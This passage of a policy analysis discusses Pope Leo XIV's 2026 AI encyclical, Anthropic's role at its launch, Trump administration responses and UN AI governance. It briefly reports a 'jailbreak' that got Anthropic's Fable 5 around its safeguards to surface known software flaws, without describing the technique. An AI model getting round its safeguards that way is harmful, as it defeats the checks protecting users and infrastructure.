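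The Vatican gave reporters five and a half hours to read the encyclical and write about it, according to the National Catholic Register's *Inside the Launch of ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026). Many bishops received only brief summaries beforehand, including cartoon-style infographics.

### Who chooses an AI system's values

AI companies try to train their models to act on chosen values, a task known as alignment. In paragraph 107 Leo objects that making AI more moral will not suffice "if that morality is determined by a few". The objection would apply even if alignment worked perfectly, because a company could give its model admirable values and still be imposing them on millions of people who had no say.

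Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models with the help of a document it calls a constitution. McLellan (2026) reported in *Pope Leo, Anthropic co-founder call for church-tech ethics partnership* that the list of contributors includes three Catholic thinkers, one of them Bishop Paul Tighe, the secretary of the Vatican's culture and education department. Consulting outsiders brings more people into the decision, but the company still chooses whom to consult and which advice to follow.

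The same objection applies to governments. Magatte's *The Pope Is Right About AI* accepted Leo's warning about concentrated power but argued that it "still applies when the few are regulators and diplomats". Trump's order of July 2025, which told federal agencies to buy only ideologically neutral models, shows how readily a government may try to decide for itself what values models should have. Leo's second chapter discusses a partial safeguard, subsidiarity, which favors keeping decisions close to the people they affect. Experts interviewed for the National Catholic Register's *‘A Hopeful Document’* (2026) praised him for applying it to AI. But subsidiarity gives parliaments no rule for deciding who should write the values of a model used in a hundred countries.

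### Data as a shared good

Leo writes that AI "tends to amplify the power of those who already possess economic resources" and of those who have expertise and access to data. In paragraph 108 he treats data as a shared good, drawing on the Catholic principle of the universal destination of goods, which holds that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone. The principle allows private property, which Leo XIII defended, but puts a moral limit on what owners may keep to themselves.

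A government applying the principle to data might open public records to small firms and researchers, or make a dominant company share the data it has collected. Leo does not choose among such policies. They would also need care, because the Vatican has repeatedly asked governments to protect privacy, and some of the data researchers find useful, such as medical records, is private.

Pope Leo also asks for "universal access to both technologies and the education needed to use them". The Lutheran Witness' *The Pope Underestimates AI* objected that access to AI is not the difficulty, since the technology is becoming ubiquitous and is replacing education. This worry is reasonable for an American school but less convincing for countries where few people can afford the best models and hardly anyone trains one.

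Magatte looked at the problem from those countries' perspective and worried more about regulation than about AI. Rules that large companies can handle, and help to write, may stop a small team in Dakar from launching. Vance had raised a similar concern in Paris. Exempting small developers would address much of this concern, but Leo does not propose it.

### What "disarming" AI means

The encyclical's best-known phrase is in paragraph 110, where Leo says that AI must be disarmed, meaning freed from military, commercial and geopolitical competition for dominance. In his launch address, which the Vatican published in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he acknowledged that the word was strong and said he had chosen it deliberately because the moment needed words "capable of attracting attention".

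Leo compared this with the Church's long campaign for nuclear disarmament, but the comparison is inexact. Governments disarm by dismantling warheads, which inspectors can count. Leo does not want anyone to dismantle AI, which he told the audience should serve everyone, like nuclear energy. He wants to change why people build it and how much control the public has over it. Inspectors can check whether a company has submitted to outside tests, but not whether the people running it still want to beat their rivals.

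The phrase therefore works better as a statement of direction than as a demand a government could carry out, except where it concerns actual weapons, which Leo discusses separately in paragraphs 197 to 200. He also considered disarmament only half the task. "We must build," he said at the launch, recalling the 2017 floods in northern Peru, where he had been a missionary. In the encyclical, his model is the biblical Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family a section. He contrasts this with the Tower of Babel, a project with a single language, technology and direction.

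### International rules and the United Nations

Leo returns to governments in the fifth chapter, on power and war. In paragraphs 201 to 203 he describes a crisis of multilateralism, the practice of many countries cooperating through shared rules and institutions. He also warns in this chapter of "opposing imperialisms", meaning powers trying to keep their supremacy and others trying to seize it, but he doesn't name any of them.

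Leo presents his remedy in a passage on the need for diplomacy. He asks for negotiated rules for digital technologies (paragraph 225) and calls the United Nations essential but in need of reform (paragraph 226). An American official might agree about reform, since Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that the UN could be constructive, though he attacked much of what it did. Leo and the administration disagree over whether a reformed UN should have any part in governing AI.

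Pope Francis asked in December 2023 for "a binding international treaty" on AI. Paragraph 225 of Leo's encyclical is less definite, since governments could satisfy it with either a treaty or another political declaration like the one at Bletchley Park. The Nation Thailand (2026) reported that Leo wanted AI "governed by binding safeguards". That fairly describes the national laws in paragraph 106, but the encyclical does not propose a treaty.

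Leo leaves out several things that a negotiator would need:

- He offers no draft treaty, or even a list of prohibited uses from which diplomats could write one.
- He does not propose an international agency to inspect companies or investigate accidents.
- He sets no capability threshold, a level of computing power or ability above which stricter rules would apply. Biden's executive order had one.
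- He gives no timetable, unlike the campaigners behind the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

A government could endorse every paragraph on AI in the encyclical without changing any law. But an encyclical has to last. Catholics were still citing *Rerum Novarum* after 135 years, whereas a threshold that seemed sensible in May 2026 might have looked outdated within a year or two.

The international part of Leo's argument has a more serious difficulty, because it relies on weakened institutions to restrain companies that he considers more powerful than many states. The essay *On Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) credits him with naming this problem but questions whether regulation can solve it. It argues that most governments lack the technical capacity, the money and especially the political will to challenge the largest technology companies, and that the UN is too fragile to do so for them. Regulation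 may then give only "the appearance of control".

The essay is perhaps too pessimistic about governments that have the means to regulate AI companies. The EU had already adopted its AI Act, and American export controls can stop a company from selling abroad. But most states have neither a market of Europe's size nor America's control over advanced technology. Leo gives these states a reason to cooperate but no way to make stronger states join them.

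Officials and journalists read the encyclical partly as policy. The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* noted that Leo addressed governments, parliaments and company executives directly. By early June the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had listed the *Encyclical letter Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) in its database of AI policies, along with laws and national strategies.

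### The launch with Christopher Olah

Leo presented the encyclical himself in the Vatican's Synod Hall on 25 May. According to McLellan, he was the first pope to present his own encyclical. The audience was mostly Vatican officials, diplomats and academics, and included Brian Burch, the American ambassador to the Holy See. The speakers were churchmen, theologians and Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research into how AI models work internally. McLellan described Olah as an atheist and a billionaire.

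Anthropic published *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), in which Olah told the audience that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, faced pressures that could conflict with doing the right thing. He named commercial survival, competition in research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He said the laboratories therefore needed informed critics outside the industry, and "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend".

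Olah asked the Church to consider three questions. The first was what the world owes to the poor if AI replaces human labour on a very large scale. He said that a few wealthy countries develop most AI and that there is no mechanism for sharing the gains with the rest. The second was what a good life would look like for individuals and families once AI is everywhere. The third was what AI models are. His team had found internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and he did not know what that meant.

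Leo takes a firmer view of this third question in the encyclical, where he writes that AI systems "do not understand what they produce". The difference matters for regulation. Leo can insist that a person always be responsible for what a machine does partly because he is sure that the machine itself cannot be. Someone who shared Olah's uncertainty could still want people to be accountable, but might also ask whether people owe anything to the machine.

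Olah agreed with Leo on the need for outside scrutiny, but Leo wanted robust legal frameworks, whereas Olah asked for critics, dialogue and attention. Olah included governments among those who should "push events in a better direction", but he did not call for any law. A company can easily welcome criticism because it remains free to ignore it.

### Did the Vatican favour one company?

The invitation had caused controversy before the launch. Anthropic was suing the Trump administration, which had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to give the military unrestricted use of it. A week before publication, the Associated Press' *Pope Leo XIV to launch his first encyclical* (2026) called Olah's presence "significant" and suggested that the pope's position on AI would become a new point of conflict with the administration. The administration could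 easily interpret Olah's place beside the pope as support for Anthropic, even if the Vatican didn't intend it that way.

Others worried about the effect on the Church. Paolo Carozza, a Notre Dame law professor who chairs Meta's Oversight Board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the invitation made him nervous and that AI companies would love "to co-opt religious communities". Some analysts quoted by the Catholic Review called Anthropic's participation a savvy business move that could help it in European markets. The company was worth about $900 billion by some estimates.

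The Philadelphia Inquirer also saw signs of Anthropic's influence in the text, because both the company and Leo, in his passage on unpredictability, describe AI as something that grows. This one word is weak evidence, since AI researchers often describe AI that way. Vatican officials declined to say who had contributed to the encyclical, so outsiders could not determine whether Anthropic had influenced it. Advice had at least gone the other way, since Tighe contributed to Claude's constitution.

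Andrea Ciucci, the chancellor of the Pontifical Academy for Life, replied that the Church needed to talk to the people who create the technology because they share responsibility for it. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the Future of Life Institute, compared the invitation to a papal audience for a head of state, which does not imply approval. His view has some credibility because his organisation campaigns for much stricter limits on companies like Anthropic. The Vatican had also been talking to other firms for nearly a decade in the Minerva Dialogues, whose participants included executives from Google and LinkedIn, according to the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

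Those replies justify meeting Anthropic, but they are weaker reasons for giving it the only industry seat at the launch. A panel with two rival companies, or with a company and one of its critics, would have shown the same openness without appearing to favor one company. The encyclical gives Anthropic no advantage. Leo's demand for independent oversight applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI or Google, and his complaint in paragraph 107 about a few people choosing an AI's morality fits Anthropic unusually well.

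### Criticism of the text and the case for principles

Several reviewers who shared Leo XIV's concern about AI thought he had been too mild. Matthew Walther, in a New York Times article summarised in Newser's *Op-Ed* (2026), called the encyclical "uninspired and unfocused" and complained that it treats AI as a technology to be managed ethically. UnHerd's *Pope Leo's encyclical fails to tackle the AI threat* (2026) compared it with earlier papal attacks on economic power. Leo XIII had denounced a "small number of very rich men", and Pius XI a "despotic economic dictatorship". To UnHerd's reviewer, Leo XIV seemed decorous by comparison, and his encyclical "more like a beginning than a definitive statement".

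Reviewers closer to the AI industry complained about omissions. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* criticized Leo for never discussing artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work, or the catastrophic risks that leading scientists associate with it. It also described Olah as clearer than Leo about the need to redistribute AI's gains worldwide. In *RTMH*, the blogger thezvi welcomed Leo's basic point that people can steer AI and should not leave it to market incentives, but found the document "weird" and noted that much of it was unrelated to AI.

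Leo's defenders reply that an encyclical is meant to supply principles for others to turn into laws. Leo made a similar point at the launch, saying that the Church had no "technical answers" and did not want to replace the experts. InfoVaticana's *Magnificent Humanitas* (2026) regarded the absence of technical solutions as the most interesting thing about the text. In its reading, Leo writes so much about education and spiritual formation because he thinks no law will be enough for a civilisation that has lost its sense of what a human being is.

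The defence is a good answer to anyone who expected a draft treaty. A pope has no special knowledge of how to test an AI model, and bishops who recommend specific policies can expect to be told that they are outside their field, as the American bishops found in 1982. Subsidiarity also gives Leo a reason to leave the details to legislators.

It is a weaker answer to Transformer, because whether AI might escape human control is part of the diagnosis, and a writer can discuss it without proposing any policy. In January 2025, the Vatican's own departments had already acknowledged that AI might threaten human survival. The encyclical's silence on loss of control may also help explain why it sets no capability threshold, since such thresholds usually reflect a fear that the most capable models are dangerous in ways that lesser ones are not.

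In paragraph 3, Leo also describes Catholic social teaching as a source of both criteria for judgement and "concrete guidelines for action". *We Have to Do It Ourselves*, in the Catholic magazine The Lamp, pointed out that the pope could have banned or restricted AI in Catholic schools without any government's help.

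## How the Trump administration answered the encyclical

When Pope Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026, he and President Trump had been quarrelling in public about war and migration for six weeks. The quarrel made reporters and officials more likely to read the encyclical as a move against the White House. Trump's team disagreed about how to respond. One adviser warned that the pope's proposals would help governments censor and spy on citizens, a cabinet member questioned whether AI was the pope's business, and Vice-President Vance praised the text after reading parts of it.

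### The quarrel over Iran and migration

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Leo became an outspoken critic of the war. In April he called Trump's threat to destroy Iranian civilisation "unacceptable", then suggested that a "delusion of omnipotence" was fuelling the fighting. Late on 12 April, Trump replied on social media that the pope was "WEAK on Crime" and "terrible for Foreign Policy". Singh (2026) reported for Reuters that Leo had also criticised Trump's immigration policy. According to Fortune (2026), popes very rarely criticise an American leader directly, and Trump's reply was at least as unusual. Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, and the leader of the main opposition party both sided with Leo.

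Trump also accused Leo of finding it acceptable for Iran to have a nuclear weapon. He repeated the charge in a radio interview on 4 May, saying the pope was "endangering a lot of Catholics", according to Michigan Public's *Rubio visits Vatican amid escalating tensions between Trump and Pope Leo* (2026). Leo replied the next day that the Church had spoken out against all nuclear weapons for years, "so there is no doubt on that point". The Holy See's record supports him, since it signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons on the first day it could.

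Secretary of State Marco Rubio visited the Vatican on 7 May, which some observers saw as an attempt to ease tensions. According to The Tablet's *Rubio reports ‘very good meeting’ with Leo despite Trump attacks*, Rubio told reporters that he had explained the American view of Iran and had a "very good meeting".

The encyclical came out less than three weeks later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that in it Leo criticised false justifications for war and the rejection of multilateral institutions. Most of the Trump officials who commented treated it as a text about AI rather than dismissing it as a continuation of the quarrel.

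### Sacks, Burgum and Vance

David Sacks, a technology investor, had been Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency and now co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. In a post on X he agreed with Leo that AI should be a tool that helps people. He then asked how anyone could stop a government with sweeping power over AI from using it "to censor, surveil, and control citizens", as in George Orwell's *1984*. Sacks called this "the real alignment problem". MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, backed him. Its vice-president, Dan Schneider, said the Biden administration had already used one crisis after another to censor Americans through social media companies.

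On 26 May, a Fox Business host asked Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, why the pope was commenting on AI. Burgum said he hadn't known that "tech editorializing" was part of the job, according to Mediaite's *Trump Official Throws Shade at Pope Leo for ‘Editorializing’ About AI*. He then went straight on to electricity prices and the power stations that AI would need. Critics had made the same complaint about the American bishops and Pope Francis. The complaint is weaker against Leo because he left the technical details to others.

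Burgum's remark also contrasted with the vice-president's view. That evening Vance told NBC News that what he had read of the encyclical "sounds very profound", according to *Vance hails Pope Leo’s AI encyclical as ‘profound’* (2026). He said that if the world came through the age of AI successfully, the moral leadership of the pope and the Church would be a large part of the reason. Weirton Daily Times' *Pope’s AI warnings match Americans’ responses; Cabinet reaction mixed* reported that Vance had read only "bits and pieces" of the encyclical.

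Vance was praising the pope's role more than his proposals. He told NBC that moral principles never change but that people must apply them differently as the world changes. That leaves the application to elected officials, as he had argued in Rome a year earlier. The week before publication, he had told reporters that he would probably agree with some of the pope's insights and might not agree with others. According to Letters from Leo's *‘The Grand Humbling’*, a section of the encyclical criticises people who treat AI safety as a brake on national greatness, and would be a fair summary of Vance's 2025 speech in Paris.

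### Sacks's warning and Leo's text

Sacks was right that Leo wants governments to have real power over AI companies. Leo asks for strong laws and for political involvement "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating", a phrase that MRC Free Speech America singled out. Officials who can slow a company down can also abuse that power. Leo demands independent oversight, but this only partly addresses the risk because he doesn't say who would provide it.

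But Leo shares much of the fear. He writes that "neither the individual nor the family should be subsumed by the State", and he warns against governments that control people by collecting their data, as the Washington Examiner noted. CSIS's *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI* quotes his call for oversight with "clear criteria", based on participation and subsidiarity. He wants communities and intermediary organisations, which stand between the individual and the state, to take part. An administration would find it harder to turn oversight against its critics if courts, outside auditors and local bodies all held some of the power, but decisions would be slower and there would be more disputes over who was in charge.

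Sacks and Leo disagree mainly about whose power is more dangerous. The New Digest's *Artificial Intelligence and the Common Good* reads the encyclical as a challenge to constitutional lawyers who assume that threats to rights come mainly from the state rather than from companies. *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley* (DiResta, Hale and Patja, 2026) likewise discusses it as a text against centralised power rather than against technology. Sacks asked only about governments, so his question does not cover a company that studies its users' private conversations or decides which opinions its model will output. Letters from Leo pointed out that Sacks invests in the firms he wants governments to leave alone, which is a reason to examine his argument closely but does not refute it.

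The strength of the warning also depends on what officials oversee. They don't have to read any citizen's messages to test whether a model helps someone break into a bank's computers. Regulating AI-generated falsehoods, which the Vatican asked for in January 2025, is riskier because someone has to decide what is false, so Sacks's objection is strongest there.

### The order to Anthropic

The Trump administration soon showed how much power it already had. On 12 June, it directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American official confirmed that the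 Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak" for Fable 5, a way around the model's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration of the technique that revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them too. Before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. The company argued that hardly any developer could release a new model if officials applied the same standard to everyone.

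Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice reproduced by Willison (2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The department probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. That law lets it inform a company by private letter that certain exports need a licence. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one so broadly, against foreigners everywhere. A year earlier, the department had announced that it would scrap Biden's export rule on AI, saying the rule would have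 stifled innovation.

Sacks could cite this episode as proof that officials will use safety powers arbitrarily, but they needed no new AI law to do so. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order with a clause ruling out mandatory licences for AI models, but the clause applied to only one section of the order and did not limit export controls. Declining to create a regulator had left Anthropic exposed to government action through a secret letter, with no published criteria to meet.

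On 26 May, the law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that a White House without a settled process would improvise under pressure, "a recipe for overreach". They expected a cyberattack to create that pressure, but in June a reported jailbreak was apparently enough.

Anthropic's position was closer to Leo's than to Sacks's. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in a statute, with transparent rules and technical evidence. Sacks could still reply that a new statute would not remove the Commerce Department's existing power unless Congress limited it, so the government might end up with two ways to stop a model instead of one.

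The directive is only a partial test of his warning, because nobody used it to censor or spy on citizens. Some people suspected that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. If the administration had a hidden motive, the Pentagon dispute is a more likely one than Christopher Olah's appearance beside the pope.

### Did the encyclical move Trump?

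Christopher Hale, who writes the pro-pope newsletter Letters from Leo, thought the encyclical was changing policy within days. His article *Pope Leo XIV’s New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent* gave two main examples: Vance had quoted the text to Air Force cadets, and Trump had signed an AI order he had earlier shelved. The dates are at least compatible with the claim.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
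|---|---|
| 20 May | The White House invites AI executives to watch Trump sign an order the next day |
| 21 May | Trump postpones the order about three hours before the ceremony |
| 25 May | Leo publishes *Magnifica Humanitas* |
| 2 June | Trump signs a revised order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department sends its directive to Anthropic |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |

The contents of the order fit much less well with the idea that it answered the encyclical. Frazier and Rozenshtein had a leaked draft of the version that Trump postponed. The draft had the same title and main parts as the final order: stronger defences for government computers, a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and repair software flaws, and a voluntary review of new models. Even the sentence ruling out mandatory licences is identical in both. Trump's staff had therefore written nearly all of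 the order before the encyclical appeared.

The main change was to shorten the review from 90 days to 30. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance, called this "a minor win for the tech industry" in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. If the White House had been responding to Leo, it would more plausibly have lengthened the review or made it compulsory.

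The text of the order is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Agencies had 60 days to design a framework under which a developer could:

- ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
- help to choose those partners, who would get early access so that they could strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

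A developer that ignored all this would face no penalty under the order. Biden's reporting rule, by contrast, had been binding.

The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service, would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. A model that treated job applicants unfairly or harmed children would not be covered on those grounds. Leo had asked for clear criteria and for communities to take part in oversight, and a classified test provides neither. Trump also promised in the order to enhance America's "global AI dominance", which conflicts with Leo's call to "disarm" AI.

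The administration also did not describe the order as the kind of oversight Leo wanted. On 26 May, Thayer (2026) welcomed the encyclical in *AFPI Responds to Pope’s Encyclical* on behalf of a think tank allied with Trump, and said the administration "led the way" in both developing AI and overseeing it. A week later, the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

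### Claude Mythos and the other explanations

The cyber abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos explain the order's contents far better. The model reportedly found thousands of possible security flaws in large technology companies' software. Anthropic held back its release and offered to help the affected companies. On 5 May Dario Amodei said that Chinese AI might have similar abilities within six to twelve months. White House officials spent weeks discussing such threats before the planned signing, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) traced the draft to concern about systems like Mythos, and a law firm writing on Mondaq also said new frontier models prompted it.

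Mythos may also explain why the order has the Treasury lead work on software flaws, a choice that puzzled people in the industry because other agencies had more experience. Frazier and Rozenshtein suggested that the reason was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's large role in AI policy since Mythos appeared. The order's examples of critical infrastructure include community banks as well as rural hospitals and local utilities.

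Trump already knew about Mythos when he postponed the order, so it does not explain why he changed his mind within twelve days. Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had spoken to him between the evening of 20 May and the next morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly passed on the industry's fear that voluntary review would become a licensing system, slow American companies and help China. Trump told reporters he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. A source gave Axios a simpler reason, that Trump "just hates regulation".

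The objections had some merit. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accepted that a company that volunteered for a 90-day review would launch later than a rival that refused. They also cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who had counted six model releases in one three-month period, possibly more than the government's testers could handle. Cutting the review to 30 days partly addressed these objections, which may have been enough for Trump.

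Trump also faced pressure from people who wanted the order. Bessent belonged to a group in the administration that reportedly took the risks of frontier models seriously, and Steve Bannon's group of Trump allies had just asked for mandatory testing. Kahn (2026) reported that much of Trump's political movement favoured regulation while technology executives were persuading him to back off.

The encyclical probably added to that pressure, and it may have helped officials who already wanted the order to argue for it. Leo may therefore have influenced the order's timing, but there is almost no sign that he influenced its contents. Vance's speech to the cadets is better evidence of influence, but on how officials talk about AI rather than on what they require of companies.

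### What the polls measured

Public unease about AI gave Trump another reason to act, but the available polls do not show how much of it came from the pope. In September 2025, eight months before the encyclical, Elon University in North Carolina released a survey that asked 1,005 American adults how AI would affect twelve human capacities over the next ten years. More than half expected more negative than positive effects on capacities including empathy and moral judgement, the ability to think deeply about complex subjects, and confidence in their own abilities.

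In April 2026 the same pollsters asked people in North Carolina about hypothetical data centres and found far more opposition than support. Respondents also strongly supported limits on AI in schools, although a majority wanted students to learn about its benefits, risks and ethical problems before leaving high school. Jason Husser, the director of the Elon University Poll, told the Weirton Daily Times that parts of the encyclical's message resonated with "many, but far from all" American adults. He was comparing the pope's themes with answers people gave before they could have heard of the encyclical.

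A third figure concerns regulation more directly but is less reliable. BitsMinds' *Trump Pulls AI Safety Executive Order at the Last Minute* (2026) reported a May poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 79% of Republican voters backed government safety testing of AI. The report gave no sample size and did not quote the question. The wording matters because a voter might support voluntary tests like those in Trump's order but oppose the compulsory ones Bannon wanted. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules.

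None of these polls asked people whether they knew the pope's position, agreed with it or had changed their minds because of it, so the polls cannot show whether Leo shifted Catholics' views on AI. Even researchers who asked Americans such questions about *Laudato Si'* disagreed about its effect. About one in five American adults is Catholic, so politicians would notice if Leo had shifted their views.

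### Common ground, or a defeat for Washington

Some commentators thought the pope and the administration were closer than their quarrel suggested. Devan Patel, the consultant who wrote in the Washington Examiner, attended the encyclical's launch and pointed to concerns that Leo shares with American conservatives: children's exposure to digital devices, the dignity of work, and distrust of people who hope to transcend human nature through technology. Two bills in Congress, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act and the CHATBOT Act, would protect minors from some of the harms Leo describes. Ambassador Burch had also welcomed the Vatican's contribution on AI.

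Patel acknowledged two disagreements, over military AI and over the wealth and power of technology companies, but considered neither fatal. The second is more serious than he suggested, because Leo's case for regulation starts from the power of those companies. Patel also hoped that the United States, with the Holy See as a partner, would rally other nations to prevent a world run on Chinese technology. It is hard to see how Leo could join such a campaign while asking governments to free AI from geopolitical competition. The two sides agree more on particular laws, especially those protecting children, than on the race with China.

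Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, was disappointed for a different reason. He thought Leo had put the Church in the "awkward role of the European technocratic regulatory advocate" when it should have been explaining what gives human life meaning in an age of thinking machines. Ball did support some oversight. He and Frazier had argued for a short period of testing before release, and he described the existing system of informal government access to models as "opaque and essentially lawless".

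Benjamin Jensen of CSIS gave Leo much more credit. He argued that the Vatican had outmanoeuvred Washington by connecting AI to the question of what it means to be human, while American politicians listened to defence strategists, executives and foundations preoccupied with a rogue superintelligence. He wanted federal grants for groups that test how AI affects people, better tracing of the minerals used in electronics, and new investment in institutions that fight misinformation.

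Jensen's account of Washington does not match the White House of May 2026. The officials who drafted Trump's order were worried about hackers and unpatched software, and the people who stopped it ridiculed it as something for "doomers". His proposal on misinformation would also face the objection to censorship that Vance raised in Paris and Sacks repeated. Jensen is more convincing on the public debate, since a vice-president, a cabinet secretary and a presidential adviser all responded to the encyclical within days. According to Letters from Leo, Musk and Zuckerberg had not commented on it publicly by the end of that week. They had already spoken to Trump, and the order he eventually signed gave the government 60 fewer days to examine a new model than the draft had.

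## AI talks at the United Nations and the AI summits in 2026

In 2026, diplomats were deciding how much authority the United Nations should have over AI, while Trump's advisers argued over voluntary testing at home. The United States voted against a UN panel of scientists on 12 February, then endorsed a non-binding AI declaration in New Delhi nine days later. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. That same week, Trump told the General Assembly he would accept no global control of AI.

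Religious leaders and campaigners wanted more than any of these meetings produced. They had some influence on who took part and what people said, but the texts show little sign of it.

### How the UN set up its panel and its forum

In September 2024, a group advising UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended creating both UN bodies, an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue. Paolo Benanti, an adviser to Pope Francis, was a member of the group. On 22 September the General Assembly promised to create both bodies in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. The Biden administration supported the compact.

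Benanti seems to have come closer than any other religious adviser to shaping an international AI institution. But he was one of several dozen experts, and a scientific panel was a fairly obvious idea, since governments had relied on one for climate change since 1988.

The General Assembly wrote the rules for the two bodies in a resolution of 26 August 2025. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes that it passed by consensus. Any government could have asked for a vote, and the Trump administration did not. The resolution leaves military AI out and gives each body a modest job:

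- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. They publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and can add shorter briefs. They may not tell governments what to do.
- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year. In the words of the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, governments and others use it to discuss cooperation and "share best practices and lessons learned". Its two chairs write a summary, but the participants do not negotiate rules.

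Guterres chose 40 people for the panel from more than 2,600 candidates and sent their names to the General Assembly for approval. This time the United States asked for a vote, and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and warned against giving authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

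The administration wanted no AI treaty, so it had some reason to distrust a scientific panel that could make the case for one, even if its objection seems excessive for a panel that cannot prescribe anything and has two American members. For example, the first report of the UN's climate panel, in 1990, helped to start negotiations on the climate convention that governments signed in 1992. The administration had also withdrawn from the climate panel in January.

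Campaigners gained more from the appointments than from the resolution. Maria Ressa, who had presented the Global Call for AI Red Lines to the General Assembly, joined the panel, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Statement on Superintelligence, became one of its two chairs. Both were well qualified apart from their campaigning, so it would be wrong to call their appointments a concession to pressure. The United States had let the panel's rules pass in August but opposed its members in February, so if pressure affected the American vote at all, it was not in the way campaigners wanted.

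### The New Delhi declaration

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. It was the fourth in the series of AI summits that Britain had started at Bletchley Park. The hosts mainly wanted to spread AI's economic benefits to poorer countries. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, repeated at the summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI.

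The United States nevertheless endorsed the summit's declaration, as did China. Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, also endorsed it. India counted 88 countries and international organisations as supporters when it published the text on 21 February.

The signatories wanted AI's benefits to reach everyone and welcomed several voluntary projects, including a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of tools for testing whether systems are trustworthy, and guidance on retraining workers. AI companies promised at the summit to publish anonymised data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages, but they did not promise to withhold a dangerous model.

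The United States had objected in Paris to a text that was also non-binding, so the lack of legal duties cannot fully explain why it changed its position. The Indian text concentrated on growth, access and innovation, which Vance had praised in Paris, and American officials had less to object to. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and minerals, during the summit, so refusing to sign the host's declaration would have been awkward.

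Some campaigners saw the American signature as a bad sign. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the industry, dismissed the declaration as another set of generic voluntary promises and thought its wide support showed that the industry approved of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought the commitments had some value but wanted governments to build on them with binding law.

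The New Delhi declaration gave the pope and the campaigners little of what they wanted. Leo had asked national legislators and international regulators in January, in his message for the Church's World Day of Social Communications, to protect people from manipulative content and from forming emotional attachments to chatbots. The organisers of the red-lines campaign wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibited uses of AI, and the New Delhi summit was one of the few occasions that year when enough of them would meet. The declaration contained no prohibitions. It did express concern for poorer countries, as the pope had, though India had its own reasons for that concern and had voiced it for years.

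### The first Global Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to EJIL: Talk! The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired it. The United Nations' proposed themes included AI's social and ethical effects, the gap between countries with computing power and skills and those without, and safe and trustworthy AI.

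Guterres asked for a global governance mechanism and said that any future agreement must put safety first, especially children's safety. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke about sexual deepfakes of women and girls. The scientific panel presented its first report, which its 40 members wrote in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026).

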